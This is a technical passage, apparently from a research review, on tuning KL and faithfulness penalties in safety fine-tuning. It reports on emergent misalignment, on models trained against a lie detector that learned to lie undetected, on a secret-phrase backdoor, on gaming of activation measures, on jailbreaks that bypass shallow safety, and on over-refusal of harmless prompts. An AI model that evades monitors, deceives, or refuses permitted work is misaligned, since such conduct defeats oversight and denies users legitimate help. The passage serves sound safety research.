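$$\tilde h^{\theta} = P\,h^{\text{ref}} + (I-P)\,h^{\theta}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\bar\delta^\top}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

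Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models, so the models were using the trace. In two of them, predictions on ordinary web text got better, so the trace had been making those predictions worse. For a safety-trained model, the equivalent test would restore the reference value along a suspicious direction and separately check refusals of weapons questions and of harmless chemistry questions. If only the refusals of harmless questions disappear, the direction carries an off-target change.

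The choice of control also matters. A random direction is too easy a comparison because it may have little effect on later layers. Minder and colleagues instead used differences between pairs of activations from the original model. In Gemma 3 1B, even these replacements made predictions worse, probably because the two models differed so much that mixing their activations was disruptive whichever direction was replaced. On web text, the researchers could not separate the effect of the trace from this general disruption.

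The replacement test also covers only the inputs the trainer runs it on. A dormant pathway has no effect on ordinary prompts, so restoring the old value there changes nothing and the divergence looks harmless. To find the pathway, the trainer has to repeat the test on disguised and unusual prompts, or under small changes to the activations like those that exposed Jiang and colleagues' altered models.

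## Setting the penalty weight against safety performance

A trainer who can measure off-target change still has to decide how much of it to accept. Raising the penalty weight λ makes the change narrower but often lowers the safety score, because some of the off-target change was helping the model pass the safety test. In López-Ávila and colleagues' training on political persuasion, for example, the penalty removed most of the improvement on general safety benchmarks.

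### Where the cost comes from

A toy model with two numbers shows how this happens. It is only an illustration and does not describe any real training run. Let $a$ be the amount of intended change and $b$ the amount of unrelated change. Suppose the safety score is $a + 2b$ and the goal is a score of 1, so that a unit of unrelated change raises the score twice as much as a unit of intended change. Training minimises

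$$(1-a-2b)^2 + 0.1a^2 + (0.1+\lambda)\,b^2$$

The first term is the safety loss. The two terms with 0.1 represent whatever restricts any change in practice, such as a limited number of training steps. The term with the penalty weight λ penalizes only unrelated change. If $r = 1-a-2b$ is the remaining shortfall in safety, setting the derivatives to zero gives $a = 10r$ and $b = 2r/(0.1+\lambda)$.

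| λ | Intended change $a$ | Unrelated change $b$ | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.196 | 0.392 | 0.980 |
| 0.9 | 0.667 | 0.133 | 0.933 |
| Without limit | 0.909 | 0 | 0.909 |

With no penalty, there is twice as much unrelated change as intended change. A λ of 0.9 removes two thirds of the unrelated change and lowers the safety score by 0.047. Removing the rest lowers it by another 0.024. Eliminating λ from the two equations shows that the score equals $(10+2b)/11$, where $b$ is the unrelated change, so removing 0.1 of unrelated change lowers the score by about 0.018. The trade-off is linear and the equations don't determine a best λ, so the trainer has to decide how much of the safety score to give up to reduce unrelated change.

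How much the penalty lowers the safety score also depends on how hard the intended change is to learn. Suppose better training examples make it easier, so that $0.1a^2$ becomes $0.01a^2$. The safety score is then 0.993 without a penalty and 0.990 with an unlimited one, a difference of only 0.003. Improving the data can therefore achieve more than tuning λ. Real training does not always show a trade-off either. SAILS, which starts safety training from a safety subspace, raised the share of safe replies with no visible loss on general benchmarks.

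A safety score can fall without the model becoming less safe. In the chemistry example, $a$ could be recognition of a request for a weapon and $b$ could be refusal triggered by chemical vocabulary. Both raise the score on a test made up of weapons questions in technical language. Only $a$ helps on weapons questions in everyday words, and $a$ rises from 0.196 to 0.909 as λ grows. The penalty then lowers the score on the technical test but improves refusal of the everyday requests. Before lowering λ to recover the lost score, a trainer should check which prompts account for the drop.

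### When the broad solution is easier to learn

The toy model assumes that unrelated change is more efficient. Research on emergent misalignment suggests that this can be true of real models. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned models to answer coding requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. The models learned to do so, but they also began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code, for example by suggesting self-harm in reply to an everyday question.

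*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) summarises an explanation by Soligo, Turner and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, 2026). On this account, a model needs a smaller change in its weights to become misaligned in general than to become misaligned in only one domain, and the general solution is also more stable. A KL penalty can suppress the general misalignment, but a small amount of further training without the penalty is enough for the misbehaviour to spread again.

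Safety training may have a similar bias. A model could learn to refuse in general more easily than it learns to refuse only weapons questions, which would fit the broad over-refusal that Xue and colleagues found. If so, the trainer should keep the penalty on until the last training step and expect later training without it to undo some of its effect.

The analogy is limited because these experiments taught models to misbehave, and a model may already contain a general "bad character" that a small change can bring out. Over-refusal may not have an existing equivalent. Safety training is also meant to generalize to some extent, since a model should refuse weapons questions even when they are disguised in ways that were not in the training data. The finding gives a reason to expect resistance to narrow training, but it does not show how much a narrow solution would reduce safety.

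### Penalties compared with other methods

The forum post on capability training mentioned at the start compared seven ways of keeping a change narrow. In one of its two settings, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to confine the harm to medical questions, using about 300 examples of good behaviour on other subjects. Adding these examples to the training data was not enough. A plain KL penalty on them worked better than more elaborate methods, such as penalising changes in activations or removing the part of each update along the gradient from the good examples. Even with the KL penalty, there was a trade-off between behaving better on other subjects and learning the medical task, although longer training reduced it.

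Kaczér and colleagues ran a similar comparison and preferred a different method. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on four sets of bad examples, covering insecure code and harmful legal, medical and security advice. They judged each method by whether it kept the misbehaviour from spreading while still letting the model learn the narrow task. As in BLOCK-EM, the bad examples stand in for a task the model is supposed to learn, so these results concern preserving safety during other training.

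They tested five approaches:

- a KL penalty against the original model;
- a penalty on squared distance between activations at every fifth layer, called LDIFS;
- adding an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights have less reason to learn it;
- a system prompt that tells the model to be evil during training, called inoculation prompting;
- mixing 5% harmless examples into the training data.

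The last approach was tested with random examples and with a selected set. The selected set contained examples that misaligned models predicted much less well than an aligned model did, excluding refusals. The table gives percentages for the medical data. The last column comes from a separate test in which the model had to learn arithmetic with the plus and times signs swapped, so that 4 + 2 equals 8.

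| | Misaligned replies, general questions | Incoherent replies, general questions | Misaligned replies, medical questions | Swapped arithmetic correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.8 | 11.2 | 51.7 | 30.0 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| Activation distance, λ = 1 | 20.2 | 11.1 | 51.3 | 29.4 |
| "Evil" direction | 0.2 | 1.9 | 29.7 | 34.9 |
| Inoculation prompting | 9.8 | 4.8 | 52.5 | 34.6 |
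| 5% random harmless examples | 4.4 | 13.3 | 52.0 | 28.5 |
| 5% selected harmless examples | 1.5 | 10.6 | 52.4 | 36.1 |

The KL penalty reduced general misalignment about as much as the selected examples did, and the model's replies were far more coherent with the penalty. But the penalty cut the narrow learning by almost a third and prevented the model from learning the swapped arithmetic at all. The selected examples had neither effect. Each figure comes from a single run, and the ranking changed with model size. In the 32-billion-parameter model, 2.5% of general replies were misaligned with the KL penalty and 7.9% with the selected examples.

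The choice of data for the penalty matters as much as its weight. In the forum experiments, the KL term covered separate examples of good behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues computed it on the training data itself, so it penalised the change that the main loss was meant to produce. A similar mistake in safety training would be to apply the KL penalty at full weight to the weapons questions, where the model is supposed to start refusing. Poor safety scores would then be weak evidence that keeping changes narrow harms safety, because the penalty also covers the intended change.

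Kaczér and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty blocks learning when a task differs greatly from what the model already does. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the penalised model also learned to answer questions in Faroese, which the original model could not do at all. It reached 44.6% accuracy, compared with 41.6% without the penalty.

### Safety training methods that change the trade-off

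These comparisons don't cover safety training. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of teaching base models to refuse, none of which used a faithfulness penalty: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning that added written reasoning about whether the request was safe, and ORPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a reference model. Each cell below gives the success rate of jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak dataset, then the share of harmless XSTest prompts refused. Lower is better for both.

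| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 55.5 / 6.0 | 59.1 / 0.4 | 51.2 / 17.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.8 / 59.6 | 44.2 / 36.0 | 35.3 / 62.4 |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 45.3 / 42.8 | 38.6 / 0.8 | 36.6 / 24.0 |
| ORPO | 21.8 / 34.4 | 3.4 / 31.6 | 18.8 / 32.0 |

ORPO beat ordinary fine-tuning on both safety and over-refusal in all three models. A trainer who starts from ordinary fine-tuning and adjusts only λ may therefore be choosing among poor options when another training method would improve both. Choosing between ORPO and reasoning in Gemma is harder because the reasoning model refused almost no harmless prompts but was far easier to jailbreak.

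The difference may not come entirely from the methods. ORPO used 11,179 prompts from a safety dataset, while the other two methods used 4,000 safety prompts and 16,000 ordinary instructions. The researchers describe the data as matched, but these training sets differ greatly for a comparison of over-refusal.

Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that no method achieved three properties at once, which they call an alignment trilemma. The properties are refusal that depends on many components, so that disabling a few would not remove it; safety that a developer can strengthen without reducing general ability; and behaviour that a developer can correct with a small, local edit.

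The evidence that steering reduces general ability comes mainly from Llama. When the researchers steered the fine-tuned model moderately towards refusal, its score on 200 general knowledge questions fell from 35.5% to 16.5%. The ORPO model's score fell from 28.5% to 11.5%, and the reasoning model's from 31.5% to 24.5%. Gemma's scores stayed stable under steering. Local edits were unreliable in both models. Steering one attention head made the Llama model repeat itself and hardly reduced jailbreak success in Gemma.

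The trilemma is a pattern in nine trained models and does not prove that the three properties conflict. Nguyen and colleagues also count ORPO's over-refusal as a failure to separate safety from ability, but the Gemma ORPO model would pass by their own definition because its knowledge score stayed stable.

A heavy penalty could work against the goal of distributed refusal by confining refusal to a few components, because using more of the model would change more of its behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues cite other research in which altering a single neuron was enough to bypass a model's safety training. They did not test penalised models, so it remains unknown whether a penalty makes refusal more concentrated. A trainer can check by adding jailbreaks and the removal of individual components to the safety tests at each value of λ.

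### Sweeping the weight

The simplest way to choose the penalty weight λ is to train the model several times with different values and plot the results. One axis shows safety on held-out target prompts, and the other shows off-target change, such as refusals of held-out near misses. A run is on the Pareto front if no other run is better on one measure without being worse on the other. The trainer can then choose among the runs on the front.

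As an example, the table shows Kaczér and colleagues' results for a range of KL weights. Each cell gives the percentage of misaligned replies in two settings, first on general questions, where it should be low, and then on questions in the trained domain, where it should stay high.

| λ | Code | Legal advice | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 / 51.6 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 19.8 / 51.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 / 52.5 | 23.5 / 22.1 | 15.4 / 53.4 |
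| 0.03 | 0.5 / 50.2 | 18.4 / 19.6 | 10.3 / 52.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 3.0 / 9.2 | 1.6 / 35.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 / 7.5 | 0.0 / 0.6 | 0.0 / 6.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 / 5.7 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.8 |

For medical advice, the trade-off curve bends, unlike the straight line in the toy model. Raising λ to 0.03 halves the general misalignment with no visible loss of narrow learning. Raising it to 0.1 reduces misalignment by another 8.7 percentage points but reduces narrow learning by 16.8 points, or about two points for each point of misalignment removed. Raising it further to 0.3 loses about 18 points of narrow learning for each point of misalignment removed. A trainer would have little reason to go past 0.1 here unless even rare misbehaviour was unacceptable.

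The best weight differs between datasets, even with the same model and penalty. At a weight of 0.03, the penalty removes most of the general misalignment caused by the code data and hardly affects the narrow task. At the same weight, the model trained on legal advice is still misaligned in 18.4% of general replies. Kaczér and colleagues used 0.1 for all four datasets because it removed roughly 90% or more of the general misalignment. On the code data, however, that weight halved the narrow learning and reduced general misalignment by less than 0.2 points compared with 0.03.

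A value of λ carries over even less well to a different form of penalty. Kaczér and colleagues tested the activation penalty at weights from 0.01 to 1 and found almost no effect. BLOCK-EM needed weights of 10,000 or more for its strongest results. The activation penalty may be ineffective, or the sweep may have stopped far too low. A sweep needs to run from a weight low enough to change nothing to one high enough to prevent the intended change.

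A short trial without the penalty helps to find this range. If the safety loss is still 0.4 after the trial and the unweighted penalty has reached 0.02, then the weighted penalty would be 0.04 at λ = 2, a tenth of the safety loss, and would equal the safety loss at λ = 20. The trainer could start with weights of 0.2, 0.6, 2, 6 and 20, and extend the range if neither end shows the expected effect. This method compares the two terms at only one moment and does not predict the result, but it avoids guessing across several orders of magnitude.

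The penalty weight needs a separate sweep for reinforcement learning. When Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty. With KL weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, it was 87.7%, 78.3% and 61.3%, so the heaviest penalty removed the whole benefit of training. These are averages of three runs on 100 held-out problems.

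Repeated runs are important because random variation can be larger than the difference between neighbouring weights, as it seemed to be with the safety-direction penalty. Even five weights with three random seeds each require 15 training runs. The same plot should include earlier checkpoints of the unpenalised run to show whether stopping early would have worked as well.

### Fixing a tolerance

Instead of choosing λ directly, a trainer can choose how much off-target change to allow and let the optimisation find the weight. For safety training with two parts of the retain set, the problem becomes

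$$\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}}(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad P_{\text{near}}(\theta)\le\varepsilon_{\text{near}},\quad P_{\text{other}}(\theta)\le\varepsilon_{\text{other}}$$

where $P_{\text{near}}$ measures change on the near misses and $P_{\text{other}}$ measures it on everything else. Each limit has its own weight, which the trainer updates after every step:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda + \eta\,(P-\varepsilon)\big)$$

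The step size η controls how fast the weight changes. Suppose η is 2 and the tolerance is 0.05. If the penalty is 0.15, the weight rises by 0.2. If the penalty is 0.03, the weight falls by 0.04, which gives the safety loss more relative influence. In the toy model, a limit of 0.2 on unrelated change leads to a λ of about 0.45 and a safety score of 0.945.

Li and Kasneci (2026) used this method in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* to repair steering vectors. The vectors were meant to strengthen or weaken traits such as power-seeking, but they also made models easier to jailbreak. Li and Kasneci searched for one direction to remove from each vector so that the model would refuse harmful requests again. One tolerance limited how far the steered model's predictions could move from those under the original vector, and another allowed no increase in refusals of harmless prompts.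 The model's weights stayed fixed, so the method was not used for safety training or to protect a model during other training.

They compared three tolerances for the intended effect of a power-seeking vector in Qwen 2.5 14B. The table shows changes relative to the unsteered model. An AI judge scored the effect from 0 to 10.

| | Jailbreak success, percentage points | Steering effect |
|---|---|---|
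| Original vector | +9.85 | +1.64 |
| Tolerance 0.001 | −2.74 | +1.52 |
| Tolerance 0.005 | −3.36 | +0.98 |
| Tolerance 0.01 | −4.00 | +0.65 |

The strictest tolerance kept 93% of the steering effect and still brought jailbreak success below its starting level. Relaxing the tolerance tenfold improved safety by only 1.26 more percentage points and lost more than half of the steering effect. The strictest tolerance is clearly the sensible choice here, but the researchers had to try several values to find that out. They also chose the tolerances for their main experiments by looking for the smallest one that restored safety. A tolerance is easier to interpret than λ, but it still has to be chosen by testing.

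Li and Kasneci also removed the limits one at a time, using a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in Llama 3.1 8B. With both limits, jailbreak success was 1.57 percentage points above that of the unsteered model, and refusals of harmless prompts were 1.80 points below. Without the limit on harmless refusals, jailbreak success fell by a further 1.4 points, but refusals of harmless prompts rose by 15 points. Without either limit, these refusals rose by 52 points, and the total safety gain was only 2.3 points. An objective that rewards safety alone allows a large increase in refusals of harmless prompts to prevent the last few successful attacks.

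The average KL divergence can stay within tolerance even when training has caused a serious fault. Suppose that 1% of the retained prompts are harmless chemistry questions and that training lowers the chance of an answer to each of them from 90% to 50%. The KL divergence at the first token of the reply is 0.37 for each chemistry question and zero for every other prompt, so the average is 0.0037. This passes a tolerance of 0.005, although the model now refuses half of the chemistry questions. A separate tolerance for near misses like these questions prevents the problem. The trainer can also limit the divergence on the few per cent of prompts where it is highest.

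Some tolerances cannot be met together with the required level of safety. In the toy model, the safety score can reach at most 0.909 if no unrelated change is allowed, so a trainer who also demands 0.95 cannot meet both requirements. In real training, such a conflict shows up as a penalty weight that keeps rising while the model stops learning to refuse. Li and Kasneci note that their method does not guarantee that the final vector meets the limits exactly, and they had to tune the starting weights and step sizes for each model. The final model therefore needs the same independent tests as one trained with a fixed λ.

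### Varying the weight with the input

A single λ applies the same pressure to every example. *Learning to Stay Safe* varies it with a risk score $s$ between 0 and 1 for each batch of training examples:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}, \qquad \beta = 0.1 + 0.8\,s$$

β ranges from 0.1 for a batch with no apparent risk to 0.9 for a batch with the maximum risk. The KL term therefore counts one ninth as much as the task loss at the lowest risk and nine times as much at the highest. The risk score comes either from a simple classifier that reads the model's activations before it replies or from a separate language model that judges the replies.

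The method protects existing safety during other fine-tuning. After 20 passes through 300 harmful examples, five models trained the ordinary way complied with about 97% of harmful requests. With the adaptive weight, they complied with 1.7% to 9.1%. With a method that uses fixed constraints, strongest on the first few tokens of a reply, they complied with 4.3% to 14.0%. The adaptive weight gave strong protection, but an all-harmful dataset is a poor test of adaptation because the risk should be high throughout and the weight should therefore vary little. A model that learned nothing from the data would also do just as well on this test.

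A more informative experiment mixed 150 harmful requests that were refused with 150 that contained a secret phrase and received harmful answers. The aim was to keep the model from learning to comply when the phrase appeared. The figures are percentages of harmful requests that succeeded.

| | Before training | Ordinary training | Fixed constraints | Adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with the phrase | – | 91.7 | 21.0 | 3.7 |
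| Llama 3.1 8B, without it | 2.0 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, with the phrase | – | 93.3 | 46.0 | 13.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, without it | 17.0 | 3.3 | 11.0 | 12.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, with the phrase | – | 90.3 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, without it | 18.9 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 12.7 |

The adaptive weight gave the best protection against the secret phrase in all three models. But the two Qwen models also had room to improve on ordinary harmful requests. Ordinary training taught them to refuse nearly all of these, while with the adaptive weight they learned much less from the same refusals. A likely reason is that the risk score was high for every harmful request, even when the training answer was a refusal, so the KL term kept the models close to their original, less safe behaviour.

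*Learning to Stay Safe* concludes that the usual trade-off between safety and usefulness results from fixed objectives. The Qwen results show that adapting the weight can also have a drawback if the score rises on inputs where the model should change.

Safety training instead needs a KL weight that is low or zero on the target requests and high on the retain set. A harmfulness score alone cannot serve as this weight, because it would be high for the targets and low for the near misses.

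If the trainer has already sorted the prompts into groups, the group labels can set the weight without a classifier. A classifier is useful mainly for large collections of unlabelled prompts, and it adds a source of error. If it misclassifies harmless chemistry questions as weapon requests because of their vocabulary, those questions will get the low weight meant for targets, and the penalty will do little to stop the model from learning to refuse them.

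## How penalised training goes wrong

Training lowers the total loss, and a penalty adds to that loss only for the changes it measures. If other changes lead to the same unwanted behaviour, the model can learn those instead while the penalty stays low. This is called rerouting, and it can happen even with a well-chosen penalty weight.

### Rerouting

Ustaomeroglu and Qu found rerouting when they trained with BLOCK-EM for longer. During one pass through the data, their penalty on 20 SAE features had largely kept training on bad financial advice from causing general misbehaviour. After two passes at a penalty weight of 3,000, about 32% of the model's replies to general prompts were misaligned. An unpenalised model had reached 40% after one pass, though with a different learning-rate schedule. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the model was misbehaving without moving the 20 features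 in the penalised direction. In this experiment, the penalty was meant to preserve good behaviour during other training.

A small example shows why the misbehaviour might return late. Suppose it requires a total signal of 1, which later layers compute as $f_1 + 0.5f_2$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the changes in two features. Without a penalty, the smallest changes that work are $f_1 = 0.8$ and $f_2 = 0.4$. If the penalty holds $f_1$ at zero, $f_2$ has to reach 2, which is five times as large, and a short training run may end before it does.

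The researchers considered three explanations. The SAE features could have changed meaning, so the penalty no longer constrained what it was meant to. The model could have used other features at layer 20, where the penalty applies. Or later layers, which the penalty doesn't reach, could have learned to produce the bad behaviour on their own.

Misalignment still returned when the researchers froze layers 21 to 32, so changes to these later layers were not necessary. In another test, they replaced the misaligned model's layer-20 activation with the original model's at each new token as the misaligned model wrote its replies. Misaligned replies fell to zero, no replies were incoherent, and 2% were refusals. The later layers still had their fine-tuned weights during this test, so those weights alone could not produce the misbehaviour.

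Because the test replaced the whole activation, it cannot distinguish between new features and old features with a new meaning. The evidence on that point is weaker. The SAE could still rebuild the layer-20 activations accurately late in training, but this doesn't show that each feature kept its meaning. A more informative second search found 20 features in the misaligned model that could still control misbehaviour when steered. They averaged 14% on a score that adds up how much a feature can cause and cure misbehaviour, compared with 24% for the original 20.

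Penalising 100 features, drawn from both searches, kept misalignment consistently lower during longer training. However, larger sets tended to make the model worse at its task, and a heavy weight on a large set could destabilise training. Penalising features at the final layer, where no later layers can bypass the penalty, worked much less well than penalising features at layer 20, although the final-layer SAE came from a slightly different version of the model.

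The same thing could happen in safety training. Suppose a penalty keeps the general refusal feature low on harmless chemistry questions. The model could still learn to give the teacher an evasive answer through features for caution or for changing the subject. A KL penalty on the same questions would be harder to avoid, because the model can't give an evasive answer without changing its predictions. But the KL penalty has a different gap, because it covers only the retained questions.

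To catch rerouting, a trainer has to test held-out near misses throughout training, not only at the end. If refusals of near misses rise while the penalty stays flat, the trainer can repeat the feature search on the current model and add any new features to the penalty. Each search covers only the routes that training has already used.

### Gaming the measure

Training can also move a penalised measure as intended without changing the trait it stands for. A small example comes from a 2026 Stanford course project, in which a student used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice science questions where the user insists on a wrong answer. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for how far it deferred to the user. The student also measured each reply's projection, its position along a sycophancy direction at layer 20.

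The direction had passed a causal test, in which adding twice the direction to the activations raised the judge's score from 4 to 90 on a separate set of questions. The table shows changes from the original model on 200 held-out questions.

| Reward | Judged sycophancy | Projection | Correct answers, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | −2.97 | −0.06 | +3.5 |
| Minus the judge's score, first run | −4.43 | +0.29 | +5.0 |
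| Minus the judge's score, second run | −7.48 | +0.22 | +8.0 |
| Minus the judge's score and the projection | −1.69 | −2.76 | +0.5 |

When the reward included the projection, the projection fell by more than one standard deviation (2.22 in the original model), but the change in judged sycophancy was not statistically significant. This is probably largely because lowering the projection by one standard deviation earned as much reward as lowering the judge's score from 100 to 0. The student ran this condition only once and did not try a smaller weight on the projection, so the result may reflect a poor choice of weight more than a general weakness of such measures.

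The reward in this safety training penalised an unwanted trait but not off-target change. A faithfulness penalty that tracks a single direction could fail in the same way, even if the direction passes a steering test.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), a larger study, found that training against a measure of a model's internals can also succeed. Cundy and Gleave trained models with help from a lie detector, a simple classifier that reads middle-layer activations. Their dataset has about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one example, a finance chief asks whether an app has had any problems with its recommendations. The app's log records that it showed unsuitable content to children, but the deceptive reply says nothing unusual happened.

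The researchers simulated human raters who prefer a convincing lie to the truth. The raters valued a truthful reply at 1, an undetected lie at 2 and a detected lie at −1, so a model could do best by learning to lie undetected. The detector influenced only these preferences. The team then trained Llama 3.1 8B on these preferences using either reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own replies and a reward model scores them, or DPO, where it learns only from stored preference pairs.

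With reinforcement learning, how often the trained model lied depended on the share of lies that the detector caught. When the detector caught 95% of lies, 8% of the model's replies were lies, but when it caught 57%, 93% were lies and the detector missed nearly all of them. DPO was much safer, with lies making up 15% of the model's replies when the detector caught 82% of lies. A likely reason is that a model trained on stored replies cannot try out new wording and discover which lies get through.

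The reinforcement learning objective included a KL penalty against a reference model fine-tuned on the preferred replies. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, the weight of this penalty determined how much the model lied. At KL weights below 0.05, about 90% of replies were undetected lies. As the weight increased, lying fell towards zero. At the lowest weights, the replies all followed nearly the same hedged template, which suggests that higher weights reduced lying by penalising unnatural wording that the detector missed. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, the KL weight mattered much less.

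A trainer can catch more lies by accepting more false alarms. In this study, raising the detection rate from about 68% to 91% increased false alarms from 0.1% to 1% of truthful replies. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90%, strong regularisation towards an honest reference model, and a separate monitor that has no influence on training. They also found that a more accurate reward model generally led to more lying at the same detection rate, so settings that work for one model may fail with stronger optimisation. The study covers only one dataset with simulated raters, and developers of large reasoning models often use much lower KL weights.

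In both experiments, the reward used an internal measure taken from the original model as it read a reply, so training could raise the reward only by changing the text. But training in the Stanford project also changed how the model processed text. This change accounts for about 27% of the 2.76 fall in the projection, which the student measured on the trained model. A penalty on activations can be gamed more directly, because the gradient passes through the measured activations and can shift them without changing a word. The success with lie detectors therefore doesn't show that an activation penalty would be equally safe.

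Many of the evasive model's lies scored just below the detector's threshold but well above truthful replies. Counting only the replies above the threshold would have missed this pattern, but comparing the full range of scores with the range for truthful replies would have revealed it.

### Safety in the first few words

A penalty may also narrow the change too much. If safety training alters only one small part of a model, later training or an unusual prompt may disable that part and undo all of the safety training. For instance, the narrow weight change that Jain and colleagues observed had little effect when prompts used one type of jailbreak.

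Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found a fragile mechanism of this kind in ordinary safety-trained models. In the models they studied, safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of replies to harmful requests. The probability of a harmful reply is a product:

$$p(\text{harmful reply}\mid x) = p(\text{harmful opening}\mid x)\times p(\text{rest}\mid x,\ \text{harmful opening})$$

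Suppose a model opens a harmful reply with probability 0.9 and, once past the opening, completes it with probability 0.9, which gives an overall probability of 0.81. Training can reduce this to 0.0009 by lowering only the first probability, to 0.001. But if something gets the model past the opening, it still completes the harmful reply with probability 0.9.

The researchers measured the KL divergence between safety-trained Llama 2 and Gemma models and their base versions at each token of harmful replies. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. They also showed that the opening of a reply strongly affects whether the rest is harmful. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of harmful requests, but only 5.4% when its reply began with "I cannot fulfill". The safety-trained version gave harmful replies more than half the time when its reply began with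 the first ten tokens of a harmful one.

These models all ended up this way without a faithfulness penalty. Training examples don't normally start with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces the later tokens of a harmful answer, so it gets hardly any feedback on them. Penalising large changes might strengthen this tendency, because changing only the first few tokens is a small change by many measures.

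To extend the effect of safety training further into the reply, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 examples of harmful replies that turn into refusals. Half the time the reply was a refusal from the start, and otherwise the refusal came after 1 to 100 harmful tokens. They combined this with training on the model's own answers to harmless requests, which has the same goal as a forward KL penalty. The harmless part had four times the weight of the safety part, so it was close to a faithfulness penalty with λ = 4.

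| Percentage of harmful requests that succeed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reply already contains 5 harmful tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Reply already contains 40 harmful tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Prompt with optimised adversarial text (AdvBench) | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings (HEx-PHI) | 54.9 | 11.3 |

Accuracy hardly changed on general knowledge (46.3% to 46.6%) or mathematics (25.5% to 25.2%), but these tests don't measure over-refusal. The harmless requests came from Alpaca, and in Xue and colleagues' experiments, Alpaca data did little to prevent refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The new model also remained vulnerable to further training on harmful data.

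In a separate experiment, the researchers protected existing safety during other training by restricting changes to the first five tokens of each reply much more strongly than changes to later ones. This preserves safety in the opening tokens but does not extend it to the rest of the reply. After training on 100 harmful examples, 88.9% of harmful requests succeeded against Llama 2 without the restriction, compared with 4.6% with it. After harmless training on dialogue summaries, the restriction reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 23.4% to 3.2%. After training on school mathematics, Llama 2's accuracy was lower with the restriction (37.4%) than without it (41.7%), but Gemma's was not.

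### Several mechanisms for one behaviour

The fragility objection conflates two kinds of breadth. A model can have several independent mechanisms that each make it refuse weapons questions without affecting its answers to chemistry homework. It can also have a single mechanism, such as sensitivity to chemical vocabulary, that affects many unrelated requests. A faithfulness penalty should discourage effects on unrelated requests, but it need not discourage backup mechanisms.

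Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, call refusal fail-open if disabling one part is enough to make the model comply, and fail-closed if the remaining parts still make it refuse. Ordinary models were fail-open. Removing one refusal direction from the activations raised the success rate of harmful requests to about 92% in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Coalson and Hong trained models to be fail-closed, using a KL penalty to protect harmless behaviour.

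Their method repeats the same steps up to ten times. It finds a direction that controls refusal and adds it to a list $R$. Then it trains the model to refuse harmful requests while every direction in $R$ is missing from its activations, so the model has to learn to refuse in some other way. The loss for each round is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[-\log p_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid x;\ R\ \text{removed})\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_\theta)\big]$$

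The retain set had 4,500 general requests and 200 harmless XSTest prompts. For the KL term, the model runs with all its directions intact. The table gives percentages, with attack success averaged over six types of jailbreak.

| | Attack success, before → after | Harmless XSTest prompts answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9 → 0.5 | 98 → 92 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9 → 1.1 | 98 → 88 |
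| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5 → 4.6 | 100 → 76 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 28.5 → 1.1 | 94 → 96 |

The models became much harder to jailbreak, but their average refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts rose from 2.5% to 12%. Coalson and Hong report an average compliance rate of 88.5% on harmless prompts, which sounds better partly because half of that average comes from general requests that are easy to recognise as harmless. The XSTest figures come from only 50 prompts per model, taken from the same benchmark as the 200 in the retain set, so the models may refuse other kinds of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones more often.

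Two further experiments on Gemma 2 2B help separate the effect of backup mechanisms from the effect of safety training in general. In one, the researchers removed only the latest direction during training, so the model could keep relying on earlier ones. Attacks succeeded about five times as often as with the full method, while compliance with harmless prompts differed by no more than about 3 percentage points. The full method's added protection therefore had little to do with refusing harmless prompts more often.

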